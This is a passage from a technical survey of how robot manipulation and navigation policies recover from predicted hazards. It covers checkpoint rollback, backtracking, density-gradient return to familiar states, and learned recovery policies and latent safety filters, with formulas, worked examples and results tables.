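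*SafeLoop* combines checkpoints with a learned risk predictor and a planned path back. It wraps around a VLA policy without changing the policy's parameters. The predictor receives three recent sets of camera images and joint readings, the instruction and the proposed action. It outputs the probabilities of a body hazard and an object hazard, and the time until each. Body hazards are collisions, getting stuck and uncontrolled motion. Object hazards are drops, topples and disturbing objects that are not part of the task.

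The training targets come from recorded runs with labelled hazards. If the next hazard of a given type occurs at step t* and the predictor looks τ steps ahead from step t, its two targets are

p = 1 if t* ≤ t + τ, and 0 otherwise

Δ = min(t* − t, τ)/τ

With a horizon of 40 steps, for example, a collision 10 steps away gives p = 1 and Δ = 0.25. If no hazard is coming, p is 0 and Δ is 1.

About once a second, a small network called the decider takes in the latest joint positions and risk estimates, then lets the policy continue, records the current joint position as a checkpoint, or rolls back. It was trained in simulation by reinforcement learning, with rewards for finishing the task and penalties for hazards and unnecessary interventions. Early in training, it also imitated a hand-written rule that rolled back when risk was high and recorded checkpoints when it was low.

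To roll back, the system selects the checkpoint with the lowest predicted risk from those that are "mature", which presumably means old enough. It then plans a path through joint space and checks that path for collisions. If it finds no valid checkpoint or path, it rejects the rollback, so a robot that cannot safely continue would still need another fallback. After a successful return, the system queries the policy for a new action.

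The simulated trials used 24 tasks from the LIBERO benchmarks with 16 random seeds each, or 384 episodes per method. With the policy OpenVLA-OFT, the wrapper reduced the share of episodes with a body hazard from 22.9% (88 episodes) to 5.7% (22 episodes). Task completion hardly changed, at 67.7% without the wrapper and 68.2% with it. Hazards per 1,000 steps also fell, from 1.03 to 0.21, so the reduction did not come only from episodes ending early. With π0.5, which was safer to begin with, the share of episodes with a body hazard fell from 8.3% to 3.6%.

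The researchers tested alternatives with a third policy, π0. One sampled a new action in place instead of rolling back, and another used the hand-written rule instead of the decider. They also tested SAFE, an existing detector that reads a policy's internal signals, paired with either a stop or a backtracking movement.

| Response to predicted danger | Tasks completed | Episodes with a body hazard | Episodes with an object hazard |
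|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.4% | 20.8% | 30.2% |
| New sample in place | 60.4% | 16.6% | 13.5% |
| Rollback by the hand-written rule | 58.3% | 7.3% | 8.9% |
| Rollback by the learned decider | 59.6% | 5.2% | 6.8% |
| SAFE with a stop | 56.3% | 4.7% | 10.7% |
| SAFE with backtracking | 58.0% | 4.4% | 9.9% |

Sampling in place more than halved object hazards but prevented only a fifth of body hazards. According to *SafeLoop*, an arm that is wedged or bouncing against something may stay trapped whatever action the policy samples next, while a rollback moves it out. This fits Bolla's finding that drawing new samples resolved very few of the decisions where every candidate was unsafe. The learned decider's advantage over the hand-written rule is much smaller, so most of the benefit probably comes from the rollback itself.

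Halting for good whenever the predictor detected a risk reduced task completion to nearly zero. The predictor must therefore raise an alarm in most episodes, including many that the policy would have completed. With rollback, a false alarm delays the robot by a few seconds instead of ending the task. But rollback can't compensate for every predictor error. When the researchers removed the camera images from the predictor's input, completion fell to 42.7% and object hazards rose to 21.9%.

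On a real two-armed robot, the researchers ran 25 trials each of folding cloth, stacking cups and putting a toy in a drawer. They retrained the risk predictor on labelled real images but reused the decider from simulation. Hazards fell by about 78% on average, and task success stayed at the level of the unprotected policy. The sample is small, but the evidence is useful because the arms had to make every return physically. In simulation, the program sometimes restored a saved state directly when the normal return failed, which no real robot can do.

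The system also has safety gaps. The decider acts about once a second, and a hand moving at 0.30 m/s travels 30 cm in that time. A checkpoint in *SafeLoop* is a joint position at which the predicted risk was below a threshold, but it may not be safe to return to, because both the prediction and the scene can change. If someone pushes the shelf towards the cart, a stored position that was 0.60 m from the shelf may now be 0.40 m from it.

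### Checkpoints that match stages of the task

A state can have a low risk estimate and still be a poor place to resume work. *Rewind-IL* (Zheng, Seenivasan and colleagues, 2026) looks for states with a clear role in the task, such as the moment just after a grasp closes. Before the robot runs, a vision-language model identifies these moments in videos of the training demonstrations. The policy's encoder turns the image at each moment into a list of numbers, and the system keeps one typical example per stage.

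During a run, the system compares each new image with the stored examples. It records the commanded joint positions at the step that best matches a given stage, and confirms them as the checkpoint once the match has not improved for 30 steps (one second). The vision-language model has verified only the corresponding moment in a demonstration, not the robot's current scene. If a person reopens a drawer that the robot had closed, the images match the earlier stage again, and the system can switch back to that stage's checkpoint.

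The alarm measures how abruptly the policy changes its plan. The system calculates the mean squared difference between each new action chunk and the previous prediction where they overlap. If the difference exceeds a threshold set from ten successful runs, and a confirmed checkpoint exists, the arms move directly to the stored joint positions. The system then discards the remaining planned actions and restarts the policy. Zheng and colleagues kept the space around the arms clear, and suggest reverse replay or a motion planner for cluttered spaces.

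They tested six tasks on a real two-armed robot, with 20 runs of each task per condition. Rewinding raised average success from 66.7% to 80.0% in ordinary runs. In runs where a person disturbed the objects until part of the task visibly failed and then stopped, success rose from 18.3% to 76.7%. Towel folding improved least, reaching 55%, partly because the policy's predictions for cloth vary even when nothing is wrong.

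In a further test, the arms moved back only until the alarm cleared. This gave a success rate of 20.8% in the disturbed runs, hardly better than with no recovery. Zheng and colleagues explain that the arms stopped on the path that had led to the failure. With a weaker detector but the same checkpoints, the success rate was still 67.5%, so the choice of target mattered much more than the choice of detector.

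Landeg and Tambe also let a simulated arm stop retreating once the predicted risk had fallen, and this improved results for two of the three policies they tested. One likely reason is that they made the arm retreat for at least 25 or 50 steps first. Stopping when the predicted risk falls may be acceptable if the robot has already moved well away.

These two studies measure task completion, not injuries or damage. They are good evidence that returning to an earlier state can restore a robot's ability to work, but they do not show that the return itself is safe.

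### Backtracking in navigation

When a mobile robot backs straight up, the obstacle often stays in view and the policy keeps steering toward it. *InFeR* (Wang, Loo and Hsu, 2025) therefore combines backtracking with turning. It detects out-of-distribution states (those unlike the policy's training data) and estimates which part of the camera image is unfamiliar. If that part is on the left or right, the robot turns away from it. Otherwise the robot replays a stored sequence of past actions in reverse. After a set number of failed attempts, it stops and calls for help.

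The tests used Spot, a four-legged robot, with 20 trials for each type of failure. The comparison system detected failures the same way but chose recovery actions at random.

| Situation | Correct outcome | InFeR | Random recovery actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked path with a short way out | Get free | 75% | 55% |
| Obstacle suddenly moving nearby | Back or turn away, then continue | 85% | 55% |
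| Dead end | Call for help | 95% | 75% |
| Blacked-out camera images | Call for help | 100% | 100% |

In some of the failed trials with a blocked path, the system marked the wrong part of the image and steered the robot back into the place it had just left. Wang and colleagues suggest adding a memory of earlier attempts. The system got a perfect score for blacked-out images, but the robot took a risk by moving without usable images. It needed five seconds to call for help because it first had to use up its recovery attempts. A robot that detects that its cameras have failed should stop first if it can stand safely.

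### Why the next attempt has to be different

After a rollback, the robot may repeat its mistake, just as it may after holding still. Landeg and Tambe list three things that can prevent this: the arm does not return exactly to the recorded state, objects have moved, or the policy samples a different action. Their experiments do not separate these effects.

How much rewinding helps depends on what caused the failure. In Rewind-IL, it removed about 71% of failures in the disturbed runs but only 40% in the ordinary ones. The main policy is deterministic, so a retry cannot succeed by sampling a better action. In the disturbed runs, the person had stopped interfering by the second attempt, so the same action could succeed. In the ordinary runs, the policy itself had usually caused the problem and could cause it again. An infeasible decision is often more like an ordinary run, because the obstacle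 that made the filter reject every action may still be there.

Several systems deliberately change the next attempt. The 2014 paper on assembly robots suggests adding small variations to the movements. *CCDP* (2025) gives the example of a robot feeling for the switch on a bedside lamp. Failed attempts show only where the switch is not, so the robot should avoid positions it has already tried.

*REACH* (Ke, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to diffusion policies. When its detector finds an unfamiliar sequence of events, the system uses that sequence as a negative prompt, an example to steer away from. The supplement, *Explicit Recovery Behavior for Diffusion Policies*, reports that success at opening a real drawer rose from 23% to 35%, and at folding clothes from 28% to 38%. Without the error detector, the success rates were only 26% and 31%. In simulation, changing the steering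 strength made a difference of at most six percentage points, and the strongest setting was not always the best.

CycleVLA does almost the opposite. After a rollback, it samples N action chunks and chooses the one closest on average to all the others, which is the chunk i that minimises

(1/N) Σⱼ d(aᵢ, aⱼ)

where d measures the distance between two predicted movements. Ma and colleagues reason that a policy trained on successful demonstrations will produce good actions most often, so the most typical sample is a sensible choice. This should help when an unusual sample caused the failure. If the policy's usual action caused it, the consensus will probably select the same action again, and steering away is the better strategy.

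The policy must also be able to do the task another way. *CARE* (2026) tested π0 on five simulated tasks and found that detecting a mistake and trying again helped little until the policy was trained on examples of corrections. Adding a system that monitors each step and triggers corrections raised average success from 31.6% to 35.8%. The training alone raised it to 40.8%, and the two together raised it to 54.8%.

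### Limiting repeated rollbacks

A robot that keeps returning to an earlier state and repeating the same mistake can loop until its battery runs out. In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, a simulated robot searching for an apple keeps retrying a blocked forward move until the episode fails. Their system replaces some of those moves and reaches the apple with less than half the accumulated safety cost. REACH makes about three times as many repeated attempts at difficult points as the original policy does.

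Each attempt also takes the robot past the hazard again. If each pass has an independent 5% chance of knocking over a glass, the robot has about a 40% chance of knocking one over in ten passes.

A *cooldown* prevents another rollback for a set time after the last one, which gives the policy a chance to make progress. A *rollback budget* caps the total number of rollbacks. SafeLoop uses both, while Rewind-IL sets no limit. Zheng and colleagues point out that their successful runs needed only 1.26 recoveries on average, but this average leaves out the runs that never succeed, where a loop is most likely.

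Landeg and Tambe use a cooldown of 50 steps and allow three retreats per episode. For π0.5, varying this cap from one to five changed the success rate by at most 0.6 percentage points. Later retreats seem to add little, but this policy failed in only about 5% of episodes, so it had little room to improve.

They also give a simple formula for when rollbacks are worthwhile. Let S be the share of episodes the policy completes on its own and F the share it fails. If rollbacks rescue a fraction c of the failures and spoil a fraction b of the successes, the success rate changes by

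cF − bS

On LIBERO-Long, where π0-FAST completed 85.3% of episodes without rollbacks, adding them cut its failures by 48%. The reductions were 30% for π0.5 and 19% for SmolVLA, a smaller policy. On LIBERO-Object, π0.5 already completed 99.2% of episodes, so spoiling 1% of its successes would lose more episodes than rescuing every failure could gain. A badly tuned trigger can lower the success rate even on harder tasks. With a lower alarm threshold and retreats of up to 150 steps, π0.5 completed 92.8% of LIBERO-Long episodes, compared with 94.7% without rollbacks.

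A cooldown should block only new rollbacks and leave the filter running, since a 50-step cooldown lasts 2.5 seconds at 20 steps a second. The designer also has to decide what happens when the budget runs out. In CycleVLA, the robot carries on with the subtask even if the vision-language model still predicts failure, and in Landeg and Tambe's system, the policy also continues. This is reasonable when the worst outcome is an unfinished task. But if the filter is still rejecting every action, the robot should use its prepared stop and call a person, as InFeR does.

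### Changes that a rollback cannot undo

Moving the arm back does not restore an object that was dropped or broken, as in the example of the tipped mug. *SafeLoop* therefore counts irreversible changes to objects as hazards or failures even when the arm returns safely. The return can also cause a collision if, for example, a box has fallen across the arm's earlier path, because an exact reverse replay will hit it.

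The supplement to REACH states that its retreat assumes a reversible environment. Ke and colleagues try to reduce the problem by detecting bad actions while the policy is still generating them, before the robot moves. Testing in advance whether an action can be undone takes this idea further.

Some changes can be reversed only with new actions. A robot can pick up a fallen box or stand a bottle upright, but not by replaying its earlier movements. *FLARE* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) trains a small library of "Reset" skills for this purpose. A monitoring model determines when the robot switches from the task to one of these skills, which returns the objects to an arrangement from which the task can continue.

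## Returning to states known from training data

A robot has a checkpoint only if it was safe earlier in the same run. If the cart is already 0.40 m from the shelf when it is switched on, it has no earlier state to return to. It can instead move towards states that are common in the data its policy learned from. Researchers developed this method mainly to help policies finish their tasks. Its weakness as a safety measure is that a common state can also be dangerous.

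### Climbing the density

The method starts with an estimate of the probability density p(s), which is high where the recorded states are crowded together and low where there are few. The gradient ∇ log p(s) points in the direction in which the density rises fastest. A small step in that direction gives the target, and the inverse model g supplies the action:

s* = s + η ∇ log p(s)

a = g(s, s*)

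Here η sets the step length. The robot carries out the action, measures its new state and repeats the calculation until p(s) passes a threshold.

Suppose the cart's recorded distances from the shelf follow a bell curve with mean μ = 1.00 m and standard deviation σ = 0.20 m. Then

log p(s) = −(s − μ)²/(2σ²) + constant

∇ log p(s) = (μ − s)/σ²

At 0.40 m the gradient is 0.60/0.04 = 15 per metre. With η = 0.01 m², the target is 0.15 m farther from the shelf, at 0.55 m. If the cart starts at rest and should stop at the target, an exact inverse model tells it to accelerate away from the shelf at 0.15 m/s² for one second, then brake at the same rate for one second. At 0.55 m the gradient is 11.25 per metre, so the next target is about 0.66 m. Each step covers a quarter of the remaining distance to the mean. With η above 0.04 m² the target would lie beyond the mean, and with η above 0.08 m² each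 target would be farther from the mean than the last.

Following the slope of log p makes the robot take larger steps when it is far from the data and smaller ones as it gets close. That slope is 15 at 0.40 m and 5 at 0.80 m. The slope of p is only about 0.3 at 0.40 m but about 6 at 0.80 m, so a robot that followed p would move too slowly when it was far from the data and too abruptly when it was nearly back.

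This example leaves out speed. If most recordings show the cart driving towards the shelf, the gradient will also favour moving towards the shelf, so the designer should set the target speed to zero, as with a checkpoint.

### Back to the Manifold: the gradient as a hand movement

For a robot that sees through a camera, the state is an image. The density of whole images is hard to estimate, and its gradient would be a change in pixels. Reichlin, Marchetti and colleagues (2022), in *Back to the Manifold*, solved both problems with an encoder E that turns each image into a point in three dimensions. They trained it so that moving the robot's hand by a moves the point by the same amount:

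E(s′) = E(s) + a

With such an encoder, the inverse model is the subtraction a = z* − z, where z is the current point and z* is the target. A step toward higher density is therefore itself a hand movement. Training the encoder took only 1,741 steps of the arm moving around its workspace.

A second network estimates the density of the demonstrated hand positions from the first image of the run and the state of the gripper. The robot then blends the nominal policy π with the recovery movement π_R:

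action = w π(s) + (1 − w) π_R(s)

The weight w rises towards 1 as the density increases. The published formula is w = 1/(1 + exp(−(ρ + 2)/0.5)), where ρ is the density. An ordinary density is never negative, so under this formula the recovery movement would never get more than 2% of the weight. The program presumably used the logarithm of the density instead.

In the tests, a real robot arm had to pick up a small cylinder and drop it into a larger one. The policy had learned from 120 demonstrations.

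| Test | Grasped, policy alone | Completed, policy alone | Grasped, with recovery | Completed, with recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary runs | 25% | 25% | 70% | 55% |
| Hand pushed away at the start | 30% | 10% | 100% | 70% |
| Policy trained with actions one step out of time | 0% | 0% | 70% | 50% |

The last row suggests that following the density gradient accomplished part of the task, since the policy could not complete the task alone. In a different task, which was to push the cylinder across the table, recovery raised success only from 20% to 25%.

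The method returns the hand to familiar positions but does not track objects. Reichlin and colleagues trained the encoder to leave out the cylinder, and the density depends on the first image, so if the cylinder rolls away during the run, the gradient still leads the hand towards the cylinder's old position. Blending would also be wrong after an infeasible decision, because the command would still contain part of an action the filter has just rejected.

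### CDSA: the gradient with a learned inverse model

*CDSA* (Liu, Yang and Li, 2024) uses nearly the same rule in offline reinforcement learning, which trains a policy on a fixed set of recorded actions and rewards without letting it try actions itself.

Their method learns the gradient without estimating the density first. It adds random noise εz to a recorded state and trains a network h to point back, by minimising

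½ ‖h(s + εz) + z/ε‖²

Suppose ε is 0.05 m and the noise shifts a recorded distance from 0.80 m to 0.70 m, so z = −2. The correct output is then 40, and multiplying it by ε² gives 0.10 m, the correction that restores the recorded distance. Several recorded states could have produced the same noisy state, so the network learns the average correction, which is proportional to the gradient of the log density of the noisy data. But noise of this size seldom produces states far from the data, so the network has to extrapolate there.

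At each step, CDSA corrects the policy's action a₀ in two ways:

a = a₀ + K₁Δa + K₂ g(s, s + Δs)

Δa moves the action towards actions that are common in the data. Δs is the density gradient for the state, and the inverse model g turns it into an action. Liu, Yang and Li first planned to predict the next state with a forward model and then adjust the action to raise that state's density. They dropped this approach because they could not guarantee that the forward model would be accurate outside the data, and they found the inverse model more stable.

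On 15 standard simulated tasks, CDSA raised the average scores of two existing methods, IQL by 12.7% and POR by 5.2%. The gains were uneven. On a one-legged hopping robot with data from random movements, IQL's score rose from 10.8 to 30.9 with K₂ at 0.5 or 1. On the same robot with better data, K₂ was 0.001, so the inverse model can hardly have affected the result.

The correction is added to the policy's action, so it is unsuitable for recovery as it stands. If the policy's action accelerates the cart towards the shelf at 0.2 m/s² and the inverse model's action is 0.15 m/s² away from it, the sum still accelerates the cart towards the shelf at 0.05 m/s². When the safety filter rejects every action, the inverse model's action should replace the policy's.

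In a risk test on a simulated map, an ordinary policy took short cuts across rivers, mountains and ice, while the policy corrected by CDSA avoided them all. But the training data for the gradient contained no journeys through these regions, so every state familiar from that data was safe by design.

### The keypoint inverse policy and its 77.7%

The object can be in an unfamiliar place even when the arm is in a familiar one. *Out-of-Distribution Recovery with Object-Centric Keypoint Inverse Policy for Visuomotor Imitation Learning* (Gao, Li and Figueroa, 2024) therefore applies the density rule to the object. The system estimates the object's position and orientation from camera images and represents them by a few fixed points on the object, called keypoints. It fits a mixture of bell curves to each keypoint's positions in the demonstrations, then averages the gradients of these mixtures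 to find which way the object should move.

The method uses the gradient of the density itself, which fades with distance from the training data, so it rescales the gradient to move the object faster when it is farther away. A simple planner delays the object's planned movement until the hand is close enough to move it. The inverse policy then converts the planned keypoint path into robot actions. When the density passes a threshold, the nominal policy takes over.

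The inverse policy learned only from the original demonstrations, so an object in a new place would normally be outside its data. The system avoids this by expressing every position relative to the object. A bottle on the left of the table then gives the network the same input as one on the right, so the same grasp works. This approach fails when the surroundings matter, for example if the bottle stands against a wall that was not in the demonstrations.

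The tests placed the object in a part of the workspace that no demonstration had started from.

| Task | Nominal policy, familiar area | Nominal policy, unfamiliar area | With recovery, unfamiliar area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a T-shaped block (simulated) | 90% | 10% | 93% |
| Placing a square part on a peg (simulated) | 87% | 0% | 80% |
| Placing a bottle on a plate (real arm) | 60% | 0% | 70% |

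The reported improvement of 77.7% is the difference, in percentage points, between the last two columns, where average task success rose from 3.3% to 81.0%. The experiments counted completed tasks but not collisions, drops or other harm, and no run began with a robot in danger. The only comparison was with a policy that almost always failed in these places. The result is good evidence that an inverse model can bring a misplaced rigid object back to where a policy can handle it.

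### Policies that learn to return

The systems above compute the way back while the robot runs. Offline reinforcement learning can also train the policy to return. *Recovering from Out-of-sample States via Inverse Dynamics in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Yao and Tan, 2023) adds small random errors to recorded states but leaves the next states unchanged. An inverse model learns which action leads from the shifted state to the recorded next state, and the policy learns to imitate that model. The robot needs only the policy when it runs.

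The shifted copies keep their original actions. If the cart was standing still at 1.00 m, a copy shifted to 0.95 m therefore teaches the inverse model that doing nothing moves the cart from 0.95 m to 1.00 m. Such examples probably weaken the model's corrections, though the effect is small when the shifts are small.

When the researchers knocked three simulated walking and running robots off course with 20 random actions, the method's policies lost 3% to 6% of their usual score. Policies from CQL, the method it builds on, lost 33% to 51%, and policies from an earlier correction method that relies on a forward model lost 9% to 21%. The score rewards movement, so it is at best an indirect measure of safety.

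In *Contextual Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the same three researchers had warned that returning mechanically to the data may be too cautious, because a better action may be available. A successor, *Variational OOD State Correction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Jiang and Tan, 2026), partly addresses this by rewarding a policy for actions whose predicted results have a high density, but only up to a threshold. The robot can therefore return to any sufficiently familiar state, not only the most common one. After the strongest knocks, the 2026 method's policies lost 14% to 21% of their score, and policies from a stronger version of the 2023 method lost 10% to 24%, so neither was clearly more robust.

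### When familiar does not mean safe

The wording of both papers equates familiar states with safe ones. The 2023 paper writes "in-sample(safe)", and the 2026 paper describes its density score as a measure of safety. To check that score, Jiang, Jiang and Tan compared a trained policy's actions, which they labelled safe, with random actions, which they labelled unsafe. The trained policy's actions scored higher, as expected of any measure of familiarity. They did not test a familiar action that causes harm.

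Training data can include accidents, and a stuck robot records the same state repeatedly, which raises that state's density. Suppose 30% of the cart's recorded states come from runs in which it stalled about 0.20 m from the shelf, with a standard deviation of 0.10 m, and the rest follow the earlier bell curve. The gradient at 0.40 m is now about −17 per metre, so the same rule that sent the cart to 0.55 m sends it to 0.23 m, closer to the shelf.

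Even if the accidents were removed from the training data, a state's density in that data would not reliably show how safe it is, because the safest state may be rare. A robot that carries hot pans spends most of each run holding a pan in the air and only a moment setting it down on a heatproof mat. The density is therefore higher for holding the pan than for putting it down, even when putting it down is the right response.

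The direct line to a familiar state can also pass through an obstacle. If an arm has reached under a shelf and most of its data come from above the shelf, the density gradient may point up through the shelf. Density is low wherever the robot rarely went, so a low value doesn't show whether the space was blocked or the robot had no reason to enter it.

A direct path back to known states is even harder to follow when the robot is touching an object. Kumar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusing Trajectory Optimization Problems for Recovery During Multi-Finger Manipulation*, give the example of a robot hand turning a screwdriver. If a finger slips, it may have to let go and grip again before the hand can return to a familiar grasp, so following the gradient directly may not work.

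Their system therefore uses the data only to choose the target. A diffusion model trained on normal runs starts generating a movement conditioned on the present state, then drops that condition partway through, so the movement's first state drifts towards a familiar one. Dropping the condition earlier gives a more typical target, but one further from the present state and possibly hard to reach. A planner then chooses which fingers should let go and computes a path to the target that respects the contacts. Another model learns to set up this planning problem quickly.

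On a real hand, recovery improved performance at turning the screwdriver by 96%, and no other method tested could attempt a recovery without a catastrophic failure such as dropping the tool. The method needs the shapes of the hand and the object, and it assumes everything is at rest before each action, so it doesn't apply to a rolling cart.

### Combining density with a safety critic

A natural remedy is to look for states that are both familiar and safe. Let C(s) be a safety critic's estimate of the harm that will follow from state s even if the robot acts as safely as it can. The target then becomes

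s* = s + η [∇ log p(s) − β ∇C(s)]

where β sets how much the estimated harm counts. In the example with the stalled cart, suppose C falls steadily from 1 at 0.20 m to 0 at 0.70 m, a slope of −2 per metre. With β = 5, the target is 0.33 m, still closer to the shelf than the cart's present 0.40 m. With β = 15, it is 0.53 m. A designer could avoid this trade-off by removing recorded states with a high C before estimating the density, so that no amount of familiarity can outweigh the harm.

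Researchers have tried similar combinations with task rewards. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with OOD State Correction and OOD Action Suppression*, argue that a robot should not return to all familiar states alike, since many may be poor ones. They multiply the frequency N of each familiar next state by a factor that grows with its value V, the total reward the robot can expect from there:

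N*(s′ | s) ∝ exp(αV(s′)) N(s′ | s)

Suppose one next state has a frequency of 90% and a value of 0, and another has a frequency of 10% and a value of 3. With α = 1, the second state gets 69% of the new weight. If the value were the negative of a critic's harm estimate, the same formula would favour familiar states with little expected harm.

*GUARD* (Gupta, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is the closest recent test. It trains one critic on the sum of two rewards, one for completing the task and one for staying in familiar states. The critic predicts future rewards, so it can steer a policy away from an action that leads to unfamiliar states several steps later. On four simulated tasks for a robot hand, average success was 96.0%, falling to 80.0% when the researchers disturbed the physics. Every alternative was at least 20 percentage points lower, including a critic trained on the task reward alone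 and a method that followed the familiarity gradient directly. On a real hand, success rose by 40 percentage points for rotating a screwdriver and by 25 for reorienting it.

These results support combining familiarity with a critic, but neither critic learned from examples of harm. A task that earns high reward but occasionally injures someone could score highly on both familiarity and the critic's estimate. No published test appears to have used a critic trained on harm together with a density model to choose the recovery target after a filter has rejected every action.

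Such a critic might work, because choosing a target means judging states, and Bolla's critics recognised dangerous moments better than they ranked actions. But the critic would have to compare states the robot could reach from its current one, which is harder than telling dangerous moments from safe ones across many runs.

### The inverse model outside its own data

Even with a well-chosen target, the robot has to query the inverse model from an unfamiliar state, where such models often fail. In the original cart example, only about 13 of every 10,000 recorded states are less than 0.40 m from the shelf, and few of those would show the cart backing away, as it now needs to do.

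More demonstrations of success may not teach a robot to recover from failure. In *EgoRecovery* (2026), a policy trained on 50 successful robot demonstrations never recovered when it started from a failed state, and adding 300 successful human demonstrations made no difference. Adding 50 robot demonstrations of recovery instead raised the success rate to 52.5%. The policy was trained to perform whole tasks, but a learned inverse model has the same gap if its training data contain no recoveries.

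One response is to collect data in the states that a safety system puts the robot in. *Interactive Diffusion Policy* (2026) describes a robot that moves out of people's way and then steers back towards the states in its demonstrations. It steers with a forward model trained on states from real avoidance movements. A designer could train an inverse model the same way by recording what happens after the filter intervenes.

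Another approach is to generate the missing examples. *Compositional Conservatism* (Song, Lee and Kim, 2024) trains a reverse model that predicts the robot's previous state from its action and the state it reached. Starting from a recorded state, the model generates a path backwards into unfamiliar states. Followed forwards, the path leads back to the recorded state, so a policy can learn from it how to return. The paper uses these return paths only in a calculation that helps another policy choose its action, so no robot follows them. The reverse model's predictions outside the data are also guesses, and a return path could pass through a wall.

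For a stiff arm, the designer can avoid much of the problem by using the density only to choose target joint angles and leaving the movement to a motion planner and the position controller, as with checkpoints. When the robot also has to return an object, the method with the best evidence so far is to express positions relative to the object, as Gao, Li and Figueroa do.

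## Recovery policies learned in advance, and when control is handed back

Choosing a good target state is often the hardest part of recovering with an inverse model. The main alternative is a *recovery policy*, a controller trained in advance to move the robot out of danger without being given a target state. At run time, the robot needs no list of checkpoints and usually no search, because a single pass through a network produces a command. The difficulty is deciding when the policy should take over and when it should hand back control.

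### Safety critics and Recovery RL

*Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) introduced the version that most later work builds on. It was designed for robots that learn a task by trial and error. A safety critic Q estimates how likely an action a in state s is to lead to a broken constraint:

Q(s, a) = c + (1 − c) · γ · E[Q(s′, a′)]

Here c is 1 if state s breaks a constraint and 0 if it doesn't. The next state is s′, a′ is the action the robot takes there, and E is the average over the possible values of both. The discount γ, between 0 and 1, makes violations further in the future count for less. With γ = 1, Q is the probability that the robot will ever break a constraint.

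The robot compares the score of the nominal policy's action with a threshold ε:

- If Q(s, a_nominal) ≤ ε, it carries out the nominal action.
- If Q(s, a_nominal) > ε, it carries out the recovery policy's action.

The recovery policy learns to choose actions with a low Q. Since a′ comes from the whole system, including the recovery policy, an action counts as dangerous only if the recovery policy would probably fail to rescue the robot afterwards.

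Discounting can put the score of an unavoidable crash below the threshold for recovery. At 1.00 m from the shelf and 1.0 m/s, the cart will crash whatever it does. If it keeps its speed, it hits the shelf after one second, or ten decisions at ten per second. With γ = 0.9, a perfect critic scores this crash at 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, so the nominal policy would stay in control if the threshold were 0.5. With γ = 0.99, the score is about 0.90 and recovery starts.

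The critic needs examples of violations before the robot starts learning. Thananjeyan and colleagues collected them deliberately, for example by steering the robot towards the nearest obstacle. In a simulated task where an arm pulls a block out from among others without toppling any, they used 20,000 recorded transitions, but 1,000 were enough for good performance. The method did much worse without training on such examples beforehand.

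Thananjeyan and colleagues measured the number of completed tasks per violation. This ratio was 2 to 20 times higher than with the next best method across six simulated tasks, and 3 times higher on a real surgical robot. In most tasks, however, the recovery policy was already in control when violations occurred. The critic had detected the danger, but either it did so too late or the recovery policy couldn't return the robot to safety. They find this encouraging because the critic's warning could be used to call a person instead, though that only helps if the person has time to act.

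These failures may occur because a critic can detect danger without identifying which action reduces it. Bolla's critics had this weakness, and a recovery policy trained on such a critic would have it too. In the block task, a recovery policy that planned with a learned forward model did much better than one that relied on the critic alone. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest that planning compensates for some of the critic's errors.

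The switching rule checks only the nominal action, not the recovery action. The robot therefore always has a command to execute, but that command may be harmful.

### Computing a fallback inside a world model

Collecting examples of safety violations on a real robot is expensive, and some violations are hard to define in terms of positions and distances. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) gives the example of a robot lifting an open bag of sweets. Once the robot has pulled the bottom of the bag up too quickly, the sweets will spill even if it slows down. The filter has to recognise that a spill is unavoidable before any sweets reach the table.

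Their *latent safety filter* starts with a world model that compresses camera images into a latent z and predicts the next latent z′ for each action. A classifier ℓ(z), trained on images labelled safe or failed, gives a positive number for safe states and a negative one for failures. The filter then computes a safety value:

V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max over actions of V(z′) }

V is the lowest safety score the robot will reach if it acts as safely as it can. If V is negative, the model predicts that failure is unavoidable. The fallback policy chooses the action with the highest predicted V.

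The same calculation works for the cart if ℓ is its distance from the shelf minus 0.50 m. If the cart is 0.60 m away and moving at 0.30 m/s, ℓ is 0.10 m, so it is still within its limit. But even with full braking it stops about 0.49 m from the shelf, so V is about −0.01 m.

A latent has too many numbers (544 in one experiment) to calculate V and the fallback policy exactly, so Nakamura and colleagues train networks to approximate them on futures that the world model predicts. The robot doesn't need to make more mistakes for this training, and nobody has to demonstrate a recovery, but the world model still needs varied data, including failures. In their experiments, the filter reduced safety failures by 63.6% compared with a policy learned from demonstrations, and it also corrected a person remotely controlling a real arm.

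The fallback may be less useful once failure is unavoidable. The classifier's training only requires a clear gap between safe and failed images, so a few spilled sweets and a whole bagful could get similar scores. The fallback policy would then gain little from keeping the spill small. The harm function in FAITH avoids this problem because it grows with the severity of the violation.

### Treating unfamiliar predictions as failures

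A filter of this kind can also choose a dangerous action because the world model predicts an impossible escape. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives an example with a simulated car. The world model's training data never showed the car entering one of two forbidden regions. When the model predicted a path into that region, the predicted car jumped to a safe place elsewhere. A fallback policy trained on such predictions would learn that driving into the region is safe.

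The imagined final state looks perfectly ordinary, so checking whether it resembles the training data would not reveal the error. Seo and colleagues instead measure the uncertainty of each transition. They train several networks to predict the next latent from the same latent and action, and calculate how much the predictions disagree, after subtracting the randomness that each network expects. The resulting uncertainty u changes the safety score to

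min{ ℓ(z), κ(ε − u) }

where ε is the highest acceptable uncertainty and κ is a positive constant. The score is negative if the state is a known failure or the prediction is too uncertain. The rest of the calculation stays the same, so the fallback policy learns to avoid both.

Conformal prediction, a statistical method, sets the threshold ε from held-out recordings. If the designer chooses 95%, at least 95% of new transitions like those in the training data should fall below the threshold. This limits false alarms on familiar transitions, but it doesn't guarantee that the filter will detect every unfamiliar one.

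This approach addresses the problem of the stalled cart, whose training data made a dangerous position look familiar. Under the new score, that position still counts as a failure if its images are labeled correctly. But if a robot is already in an unfamiliar state, every action may have an uncertainty above ε. The filter then rejects them all, and the fallback policy has only unreliable predictions to choose from.

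### Following the critic without a forward model

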